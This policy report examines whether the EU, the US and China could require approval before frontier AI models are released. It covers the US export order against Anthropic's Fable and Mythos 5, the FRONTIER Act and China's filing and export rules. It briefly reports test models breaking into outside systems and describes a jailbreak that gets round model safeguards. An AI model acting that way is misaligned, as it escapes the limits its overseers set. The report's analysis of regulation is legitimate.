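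A fine could be large because it is based on worldwide turnover. Suppose the developer has revenue of 1,200 a year worldwide, 240 of it from the EU. The maximum fine would be 36, or 3% of its worldwide revenue, which is much less than the 240 a year it would lose by leaving the EU. The fine would therefore be unlikely to drive the developer out, but it might be too small to change a decision the developer cared strongly about.

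The power to restrict a model has no effect when the developer is already withholding it. Virkkunen has said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). But a model can still cause harm before it reaches any market. During testing, three Anthropic models, including Mythos 5, broke into outside organisations' systems. Anthropic said the models had not tried to escape, and blamed a misunderstanding with its testing partner that had left them connected to the internet.

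If the EU added pre-approval to the Act but applied it only to models being placed on the EU market, the Commission still could not make Heron's developer submit a safety case while the model stayed in California.

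## Could the United States make release conditional on approval?

Unlike the European Commission, the American government can delay a model that stays in California. In June 2026 a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models for customers worldwide. But both models had already launched, and the order relied on export law, which has no procedure for judging whether a model is safe. No federal law makes developers wait for approval, and none of the main proposals in Congress would. Congress could probably write such a law that would survive in court, but there is little sign that it will do so soon.

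### The order of 12 June

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both ran on the same underlying model. Fable had extra safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer restrictions and went to a limited set of users.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a government letter requiring it to cut off every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company switched both models off for everybody and kept its other models running. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes this as the first known use of American export controls of this kind.

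The government feared a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The safeguards were the main difference between Fable and Mythos, so a good enough jailbreak would give any member of the public Mythos's ability to find and exploit security flaws. Officials said a trusted partner had found a jailbreak. CNN learned that the partner was Amazon (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

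Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the reasons for it. The company said the letter gave no details and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was to ask Fable to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. In a demonstration it turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and Anthropic said other public models could find them too. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours. None found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

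Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, and the Commerce Department does not appear to have published its evidence. The company's wider argument is harder to dismiss. It suspects that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly every frontier launch. An authority reviewing safety cases would have the same problem, and would need to decide in advance which jailbreaks to tolerate.

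Officials and the company negotiated for more than two weeks. The Commerce Department first let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to "trusted" American organisations (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). The less restricted model therefore came back before the safer one, which makes sense because officials can vet a short list of organisations but not the general public.

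On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out the terms in a letter. According to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*, Anthropic agreed to do more to find and fix security risks, to work with officials on security protocols for Fable, Mythos and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose licensing requirements if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. An unnamed source told the outlet that Anthropic had also added a safeguard against jailbreaks of this kind.

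### Why did a rule about foreigners stop Americans too?

American export law covers technical information as well as goods. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled designs to a French colleague in the same office, the law treats this as an export to France, known as a "deemed export". The usual rule exempts foreigners with permanent residence in the United States, but the June order, as Anthropic described it, covered any foreign national.

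CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. In principle, Anthropic could have kept serving American citizens, but it would have had to know which users were citizens. An internet address shows roughly where a person is, but not their citizenship. Many people also reach a model through another company's product, so Anthropic may not know who they are. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's view that an order this broad left it no choice.

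Withholding a model from one country makes economic sense when the developer can still launch it in others. The Commerce Department's order removed that option because it restricted access to Fable by nationality, and the developer could not separate users that way, at least at a few hours' notice. If the order had blocked only people outside the United States, Fable would have stayed available inside the country.

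The order had this effect only because Anthropic had not already checked its users' nationality. A developer that knew each customer's nationality could obey a similar order by cutting off foreigners and continuing to serve Americans. Export controls would then do nothing to stop Americans from misusing the model. They are an awkward substitute for an approval law because they regulate who receives a technology and give the government no general power to decide whether it is safe to release.

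### How close did this come to pre-approval?

When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". From 12 June until that decision, Anthropic could lawfully offer Fable only to Americans, and in practice could not offer it to the public. If this had happened before 9 June, it would have looked very much like pre-approval.

In a second case, in late June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI said it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default", which suggests that it complied for the time being. This was only a request, but OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a competitor. The AZB reports that critics asked how officials decided which organisations to trust.

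The June order is good evidence that a host state can stop a model worldwide. Anthropic thought the order was mistaken and had hundreds of millions of users, but it complied the same evening. It had no practical way to continue elsewhere, because its headquarters and most of its senior staff were within reach of American courts. Customers in Berlin and Tokyo lost access to Fable, though their governments had no part in the decision.

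It is much weaker evidence that the United States could run an approval system. The government acted on one reported flaw and did not review a full safety case. It had published no standard for Fable to meet, so Anthropic could not have known beforehand what would satisfy it. The government had also helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but nobody had to reach a decision by 9 June, so Anthropic could go ahead without one. Under pre-approval, an official would have had to approve the release and might have looked more closely. That official might also have approved Fable and then learned about the jailbreak a few days later.

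### What does Executive Order 14409 require of developers?

In an order signed ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump asked developers of advanced AI to cooperate before release but imposed no requirements on them. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified way of measuring how good models are at hacking and a voluntary framework for access to the best ones. The administration finalised the framework in August.

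Suppose the developer of Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, takes part. It asks whether Heron is a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency decides by applying the classified threshold. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing Heron to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. If the developer does none of this, it can still launch Heron on Tuesday without breaching the order.

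The 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, so the government might see it well before the public does. But the threshold measures only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the framework. Because the threshold is secret, a developer may struggle to predict whether its model will qualify, although agencies can share their assessments.

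Tech Policy Press notes that both the May draft and the final executive order rule out an "FDA for AI", as some officials had earlier described the planned system, after the agency that approves new medicines in the United States. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The draft had allowed up to 90 days of government access, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) reports that even after the final order set the period at 30 days, the White House insisted that it was not conducting oversight of AI models.

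The Commerce Department then imposed what amounted to a licensing requirement on Anthropic. This did not breach the order, because section 3(c) only stops officials from treating that section as a source of licensing powers, and section 5(a) preserves any powers agencies already have under other laws, including export law. Washington had only declined to create a new power to hold back a model, though a developer reading the order in early June might reasonably have concluded that it had given up that power altogether.

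### Who could block a model under the proposals in Congress?

Three proposals would explicitly empower the government to stop a dangerous model: the FRONTIER Act in the House, the Senate negotiators' draft and the draft Anthropic is circulating.

| Proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | At what stage | What courts do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The Secretary of Commerce | A preliminary judgement that the risk is catastrophic and imminent, then a written finding | Development, internal use or release | Review the final order, but not the provisional one except on some constitutional grounds |
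| Senate draft | The government, with details unsettled | A judgement that the model is unsafe | Release | Hear a challenge from the company |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | A foreseeable, imminent risk of catastrophic harm from listed causes | Release or use | Decide whether to suspend the model |

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the most detailed procedure. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by helping someone with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

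The bill relies on private evaluators, licensed by the Commerce Department, to identify dangerous models. Any developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain one. The evaluator could examine unredacted records at any time. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

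Suppose Heron's evaluator reaches this conclusion on the Friday before the planned launch. The Secretary hears by Monday and blocks the launch that day with a provisional order, without warning the company first if the danger leaves no time to do so. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep Heron off the market longer, the Secretary must issue a final order and explain in writing the facts that support it. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding. Heron could therefore be off the market for about four and a half months before the Secretary had to review the facts again.

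The order would also cover Heron's foreign customers, because the bill's definition of deployment includes making a model available in foreign commerce. It could also stop the company from using Heron internally. Violating the order would carry a fine of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. A very large company might afford the fines for a while, but its executives would probably take the threat of prison more seriously.

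But if the evaluator finds nothing wrong, or has not finished by Tuesday, Heron launches. The company has to publish a report on Heron's capabilities and risks by then, but it can launch Heron before anyone has read the report.

Anthropic's draft has similar thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage and also gives evaluators 72 hours to report. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. That list leaves out nuclear and chemical weapons. The draft requires the Commerce Department to persuade a judge before suspending a model, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary could act first and defend the decision later. This protects developers from another letter like the one of 12 June, but could delay action against a model that was about to cause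 a disaster. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

The Senate draft is harder to judge because its negotiators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, had published no text by mid-September. Stan reports that aides told Reuters it would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government should have or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test models. If the final text required developers to wait for the test results before launching a model, it would come closer to pre-approval than either of the other two.

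### Would the FRONTIER Act have prevented the June order?

The FRONTIER Act seems meant to stop officials from improvising. The bill would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask a court to strike down any restriction that did not follow that procedure.

However, the clause applies only when officials act, at least in substantial part, on the ground of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could say that a jailbreak raised an ordinary national security concern rather than a catastrophic one and use export law as before, which would leave officials freer to act on a modest danger than on a grave one. Anthropic's draft appears to close this gap by barring every other department, agency or officer from suspending a model, though the text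 is known publicly only through press reports.

Congress could turn the FRONTIER Act into a pre-approval law with little redrafting. Evaluators would already be examining the largest developers' models, and Congress could bar those developers from releasing a model until the Secretary has received and accepted a favourable report from an evaluator. The standard would need more thought, because the bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is much more permissive than the fixed limit of one in ten million a year that Buhl and colleagues used in their sample safety case. A developer expecting enormous benefits could use them to justify a considerable chance of disaster.

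### Where do these proposals stand?

None of them is close to becoming law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees the same day. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no further action up to early September. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared House committees and none had reached a vote of the full chamber, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

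Trahan has since started rewriting the bill. She released an outline on 19 November but not the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The July text would have stopped individual states from requiring any approval before release. Under the new outline, state laws that protect people more than the federal law would remain in force. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

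Obernolte hopes to pass a different kind of measure before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) describes a bill that would establish a centre for AI standards and testing inside the Commerce Department, with $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. The article mentions no power to block a model.

Bills that have not passed by 3 January expire, and their supporters must introduce them again. No member of Congress appears to have introduced either the Senate draft or Anthropic's draft as a bill.

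### Does export law really allow this?

Anthropic never challenged the June order in court, so no judge has ruled on whether it was lawful. The company had a strong reason not to sue, since negotiation brought its models back in under three weeks and a lawsuit might have taken months.

A lawsuit would probably have started with the meaning of "export". Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a deemed export is the release of technology or source code to a foreigner. People who query Fable get answers but not its weights. In several advisory opinions since 2009, the department has distinguished letting customers use software on a remote computer from exporting the software. A Biden-era rule from January 2025 required licences for sending the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad but did not restrict ordinary use of those models through an API. The Trump administration announced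 in May 2025 that it was dropping the rule.

The government could reply that some of a model's answers, such as working instructions for breaking into a certain kind of system, count as controlled technology. It could also point out that export law lets the department restrict what Americans do to help foreign military intelligence services. Both arguments address the dangers officials had in mind, but they do not easily justify stopping a Canadian civilian from using Fable to write letters. The order had a stronger legal basis where it covered Anthropic's foreign engineers, since some of them presumably worked with the model's code and weights.

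In February 2026 the Supreme Court refused to find a power to impose tariffs in an emergency law that does not mention them, which would have encouraged Anthropic's lawyers. A developer could similarly argue that Congress never gave the Commerce Department a general power over AI services. But export law gives the department wide discretion, and judges are usually reluctant to second-guess national security decisions. Congress has also exempted most export control decisions from the normal rules for challenging a government agency, so a company would be left to argue mainly that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

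One such constitutional argument is that the government did not explain its decision. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled in favour of Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that President Obama had ordered to sell its wind farms near a naval site in Oregon. The court held that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond. Anthropic, which said it received some verbal evidence and a letter without details, might have made a similar complaint. It would probably have won the right to an explanation, but not necessarily the return of its models.

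Another limit is that export regulations generally do not apply to software that its owner has published for anyone to download. The developer of an open-weight model might therefore argue that it needs no licence to publish the weights, although this is the only kind of release that nobody can reverse. The government would need a new law to control open-weight releases reliably.

### Would an approval law violate free speech?

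Congress could settle the arguments about export law by passing a statute that clearly covered AI models. The statute would still have to comply with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts applying it are especially suspicious of prior restraint, meaning rules that require permission before someone speaks.

A close precedent is the export licence that the government required in the 1990s before anyone could post certain encryption programs online. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued, and in 1999 an appeals court panel agreed with him that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. In 2000 another appeals court held that source code is protected speech, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger. Neither case produced a final ruling on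 whether the licensing system was constitutional.

Model weights have a weaker claim to protection as speech than source code does, because programmers write code partly for each other to read, while no one can read an idea from a list of billions of numbers. A model's output may have a stronger claim, since people have a right to receive information as well as to express it. Courts have barely begun to address this question. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide declined to hold, at that early stage, that a chatbot's output was speech.

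If judges did treat a model as speech, pre-approval would be legally vulnerable because a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court considered a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. It held that the censor must bear the burden of proof, that any such board must decide quickly, and that a court must review a refusal promptly.

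Courts would more likely look at what the government was trying to control. A rule about whether Heron can help someone build a weapon concerns what the model does, regardless of any opinion it expresses. Judges usually apply a more lenient test to such rules. In January 2025 the Supreme Court used such a test to uphold the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose its American distribution. An approval law aimed at a short list of catastrophic abilities, with published criteria and firm deadlines, would have a good chance of being upheld. A law that also let officials refuse a model for political bias would deserve to be struck down, and probably would be.

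The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers raise some of the same questions. Its deadlines and the burden it places on the Secretary would help it survive a court challenge. The Act is most vulnerable over the first 45 days, when a company could bring only certain constitutional claims in court. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association of technology companies, warned in March that an overly restrictive approach "may invite legal challenge", according to Broadband Breakfast.

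### Does Washington want an approval law?

The Trump administration acted within days when it thought Fable was dangerous, but it has not asked Congress for a general approval system. CNA reports that Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI down as "negative forces". A government can dislike permanent rules and still want to be able to intervene when it chooses, and the present arrangement lets it do that with little explanation.

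This kind of discretion causes problems that an approval law might avoid. Developers cannot plan for a rule that does not exist until a letter arrives. Discretion also invites suspicion about the government's motives. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company disagreed with it over mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. There is no good evidence that this dispute led to the June order, but a published standard that applied to every developer would have made it easier to tell. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair statutory process.

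The elections in November improved the prospects for regulation. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, according to Lau and colleagues. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new caucus on AI safety, and Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have authority to halt catastrophically risky models. But these are mostly calls for a power to stop models, and hardly anyone in Congress is publicly asking for a rule requiring approval before release.

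Democrats also lack the votes to pass a strict law on their own. They will have 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, far more than Democrats have. An approval law would therefore need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes to override his veto. At a panel in early December, two of the three speakers doubted that any comprehensive federal AI law would pass within a year, and the third expected some federal action but questioned how comprehensive it would be (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

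A serious accident or a president with different views could change this quickly. Some members of Congress would still worry that making American developers wait would help their Chinese competitors.

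## Could China make release conditional on approval?

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, already reviews and tests most new chatbots before Chinese developers can offer them to the public in China. This is closer to pre-approval than anything in American or European law. But the tests mainly concern political and other unwanted content, and they do not apply to models that a company uses internally or publishes for people abroad to download. In October 2026 the government proposed export controls that would cover some of those downloads, with generous exceptions.

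### What does a company have to file?

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which seven government bodies issued in July 2023. They built on an older system. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), a guide to China's AI rules by the Chinese law firm Han Kun, begins with regulations from March 2022 that required providers of influential recommendation algorithms to file details of the algorithms and assess their security.

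The Interim Measures extend both duties to generative AI services with "social mobilisation capabilities or public opinion attributes", as Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) translates the phrase. In practice, this includes most chatbots open to the public.

Suppose a company in Hangzhou wants to launch a chatbot built on its own new model. It must make a fairly simple filing that describes its algorithm and a much more demanding one for the model. For the model filing, it gives the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration a security assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The office reviews the file and passes it to Beijing.

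The company does the assessment itself or pays someone else to, following a 2024 technical standard. The standard requires staff to read at least 4,000 randomly chosen pieces of training data, of which at least 96% must be acceptable. They then ask Egret 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. Egret must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. It may refuse no more than 5% of a set of permitted questions on subjects such as Chinese history and the political system, which stops the company from passing by blocking everything near politics. A national standard with broadly the same approach took effect in November 2025.

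Officials run their own tests too. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that a team from the regulator had tested the company's model in the company's conference room. The employee said the company had to guess why the model failed and that it took months to pass.

The Interim Measures set no deadline for a decision, and lawyers mostly estimate that one takes three to six months. The search company Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, when the regulator cleared the first group of services.

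By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The total at the end of 2025 was 748, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The regulator accepted 497 services in the first ten months of 2026, more than the 446 it accepted in all of 2025. It does not publish the number it rejected.

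### Is filing the same as approval?

On paper, China does not make release conditional on approval. Chinese law distinguishes filing a document from obtaining a licence, and the text of the Interim Measures does not require a licence to launch a chatbot. Older rules even let a company file its algorithm up to ten working days after the service starts.

In practice, a company waits for the regulator before releasing a new public chatbot. Baidu waited more than five months, even though it badly wanted to compete with ChatGPT. Local officials in Chongqing reported in 2024 that they had ordered a company to stop offering a generative AI service it had not filed. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) calls the system a licensing regime. The regulator can also delay a service for reasons unrelated to its quality. The *Financial Times* reported in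 2025 that the regulator was holding up AI features from Apple and Alibaba because of trade tensions with the United States.

The requirements are lighter for companies that build on someone else's model. If an app uses a filed model through an API, its developer only has to register it with the local office. Developers had registered 955 apps and features this way by the end of October. The app must display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

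It is less clear what happens when a developer updates a model it has already filed. The Cyberspace Administration recorded 133 new filings in September and October but only one change to an existing filing. Developers update their models far more often than that, so either new versions count as new filings or many updates go ahead without a published filing. A pre-approval system for frontier models would need a rule for updates, because a large update can make a model much more dangerous.

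China's filing requirement seems to work as an approval requirement for a company's first public chatbot, and as a weaker requirement for later versions and for apps that use another company's model.

### How does the file compare with a safety case?

Egret could give unacceptable answers to 100 of the 1,000 test questions and still pass. The limit in Buhl and colleagues' sample safety case was one in ten million a year. The two figures measure different things, but they show how different the aims are. A 10% failure rate may be tolerable if the failures are rude or politically awkward answers, but it would be absurd if they were working instructions for a biological weapon.

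The 2024 standard lists 31 risks, and most have little to do with catastrophes:

| Type of risk | Number | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content against "core socialist values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false information |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, sex, age or health |
| Commercial wrongdoing | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaking trade secrets |
| Harm to individuals' rights | 7 | Invasion of privacy, damage to reputation or health |
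| Unreliability in specialised uses | 2 | Inaccurate medical information |

None of the 31 is about a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction or escaping its developer's control, though a few questions about terrorism might touch on weapons. Elsewhere, the standard tells developers to watch for models that can deceive people or copy themselves, and for people using AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons, but it sets no test for any of these.

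Chinese officials know about the dangers of frontier AI. In September 2025 a government-backed standards committee published a new version of its AI safety framework. The framework discusses loss of control and knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but it is voluntary.

The binding changes of the past two years have mostly kept the focus on content and users. In March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration issued rules requiring visible and hidden labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video (Singh, 2025, *China moves to boost AI oversight with focus on safety, data protection*). An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mentions monitoring AI risks only in general terms. New rules on chatbots that imitate human personalities took effect in July. The draft told companies not to design these services to be addictive, and to have a person take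 over if a user talks about suicide (PocketGamer.biz, *China tightens rules on emerging gen AI tech*).

To turn the filing system into a review of safety cases, the regulator would therefore have to change what it looks for. It already has the forms and the testers, and it already makes companies wait. But it would need different experts, since someone who can spot a subversive answer may not know whether a model could help design a pathogen.

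### Which releases escape the filing rules?

The Interim Measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. If the Hangzhou company used Egret only to write its own software, or sold it only to customers in Brazil, it would not have to file anything, however capable Egret was.

A company does not have to file just because it publishes a model's weights on a foreign website. Anyone who used those weights to run a public chatbot in China would have to file that chatbot, but people using them elsewhere would not.

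So the filing system is mainly a condition for entering the Chinese market, and any state could impose a similar one. China had more than 700 million users of generative AI by mid-2026, according to an official report described in UDN's *大陸生成式AI用戶破7億 普及率逾5成 從「嘗鮮」走入日常* (2026). But to control what its developers release abroad, China needs another law.

### What would the export controls of October 2026 cover?

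Beijing began considering such a law in the summer. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's best models, including unreleased ones. In *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026), Trivium China guessed that Beijing had seen Washington control access to models such as Mythos and wanted to be able to do the same.

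On 16 October the ministries of commerce and science proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. AI accounts for 23 of them, according to KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026). The proposal would ban the export of six of these and require a licence for the other 17, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The comment period closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still describes the changes as a proposal.

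ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that, under the draft rules, a company would need a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of any model that was trained with at least 10^26 operations, has at least two trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), or ranks among the world's top ten.

No released Chinese model had reached the computing threshold by 20 October. The closest had used roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. ChinaTalk counts four released models with more than two trillion parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. Developers could stay under the parameter threshold by building slightly smaller models. The top-ten test is vague, because the draft does not name a ranking and a model could qualify on a single measure, such as safety or number of users.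 It would also be hard to apply before release, since a model that nobody outside the company has tested would not appear in any public ranking.

Under the draft, foreigners could still use restricted models through an API, an app or a website. In its published answers, which ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces in full, the ministry says the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Installing a restricted model on a computer abroad meets that test, but answering a foreign customer's questions from a server in Hangzhou does not. The draft is therefore much narrower than the American order of June, which cut foreigners off from two models entirely.

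Open-weight models get favourable treatment. Publishing the weights of a restricted model would qualify for an automatic licence. The ministry says the export could then proceed almost as soon as the company reports it. Technology that is already public would need no licence.

Suppose Egret has 2.4 trillion parameters and the draft becomes law unchanged.

| What the company does with Egret | Filing rules | Proposed export controls |
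| --- | --- | --- |
| Opens a chatbot to the public in China | File and pass the tests | Do not apply |
| Uses it only in its Hangzhou office | Do not apply | Do not apply |
| Sells API access to customers abroad | Do not apply | Do not apply |
| Runs it on its own cloud servers abroad | Do not apply | Licence, probably automatic |
| Installs it in a foreign bank's data centre | Do not apply | Licence, with no promise that it is automatic |
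| Publishes the weights for everyone | Do not apply to publication alone | Licence, probably automatic |

The last two rows are odd from a safety point of view, because giving Egret to one bank could require a real review, while publishing its weights worldwide would require little more than a form. Once the weights were public, the company could install them at the bank without a licence. This difference makes more sense if Beijing mainly wants to protect valuable technology without harming its open-weight developers.

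Parts of the draft address severe misuse. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), it would ban the export of AI systems that generate malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, and require export licences for some tools that find software vulnerabilities. But these rules govern exports, so they would not stop a company from releasing the same system in China.

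### Does China already require a step before publication?

One part of the October announcement took effect immediately. Until the new catalogue is ready, companies must register with the commerce ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give licensing a model's weights to someone abroad as an example of such an export. It is less clear whether putting the weights online also counts, but ChinaTalk notes that the registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open release.

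Some developers have acted as though it does. Within a week, MiniMax said it had registered the open release and foreign licensing of some recent and forthcoming models, according to Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. A social media account linked to the state broadcaster said DeepSeek had also completed the process.

The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) calls this approval, but the companies had finished registering six days after the system began. Officials could hardly have examined a safety case for each model in that time. Registration looks more like the notification described at the start of this report, but with registration the government learns about a model before the weights become public, which is an important difference.

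China could probably turn its licensing rules into a pre-approval requirement more easily than the United States could, because the ministries can revise the catalogue themselves and a developer would have little chance of defeating them in court. The ministries could end automatic licensing for open releases and require an approved safety case before publication. To cover every release, they would also have to extend the rules to API access and domestic launches.

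Moving abroad might not help a developer avoid this. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, had moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, but Chinese authorities still had the deal reversed. The draft would bring similar sales under export control.

The stronger obstacle is that Beijing benefits from open release. ChinaTalk argues that publishing weights has won Chinese companies trust and users around the world, at some cost in revenue. According to an official report described by UDN, Chinese models held the top six places in a worldwide ranking by use. A strict approval rule would put some of that trust and use at risk, and announcing one in advance might lead companies to publish quickly before it took effect. ChinaTalk already sees this incentive in the October draft.

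### Why do open-weight models limit every state's control?

No government can recall published weights, and users can train the model further on their own machines, which often removes its refusals at little cost. In a safety case for an open-weight model, the developer therefore has to show that the model lacks dangerous abilities even after other people have tried to add them, and cannot rely on filters or refusal training. As models improve, fewer will pass, and at some point requiring a safety case could amount to a ban on publishing the best models.

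This also affects countries that host no frontier developer. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes Indian businesses that use models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. If Beijing stopped new releases, those businesses could keep running the versions they had downloaded, and neither India nor China could recall a dangerous one.

Open-weight models still trail the best closed ones. In September 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the Intelligence Index, which the company Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests. Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 for its own open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ahead of two other Chinese models, GLM-5.3 at 45 and Kimi K3 at 44. The gap of about 12 points matters to a business that wants the best model, but less to a criminal if the weaker model is good enough for the crime.

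### What if only one host state requires approval?

If the United States required approval and China did not, customers in other countries could turn to Chinese models while they waited for American ones. Some would accept lower quality, particularly if the model was free to download. American developers would lose sales, and the rule would protect the world less than expected.

The United States would still benefit somewhat from requiring approval even if China did not. Suppose American models gain a dangerous ability in January and Chinese open-weight models gain it in September. An American rule that kept the ability out of released models would give everyone eight months to prepare, for example by fixing vulnerable software. These dates are invented, but the closer Chinese developers are to American ones, the less time the rule gives. The rule might also slow Chinese developers a little,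 since they can learn from American models once those are available. In 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models.

If China acted alone, users would lose access to new Chinese models, including the leading open-weight ones, but could still buy access to better closed models from American companies. Because Chinese developers are behind American ones, the rule would do little to delay the first model with a new dangerous ability. It could do much more to delay the first such model that anyone can download and keep, as long as no American or European developer released the weights of an equally capable one.

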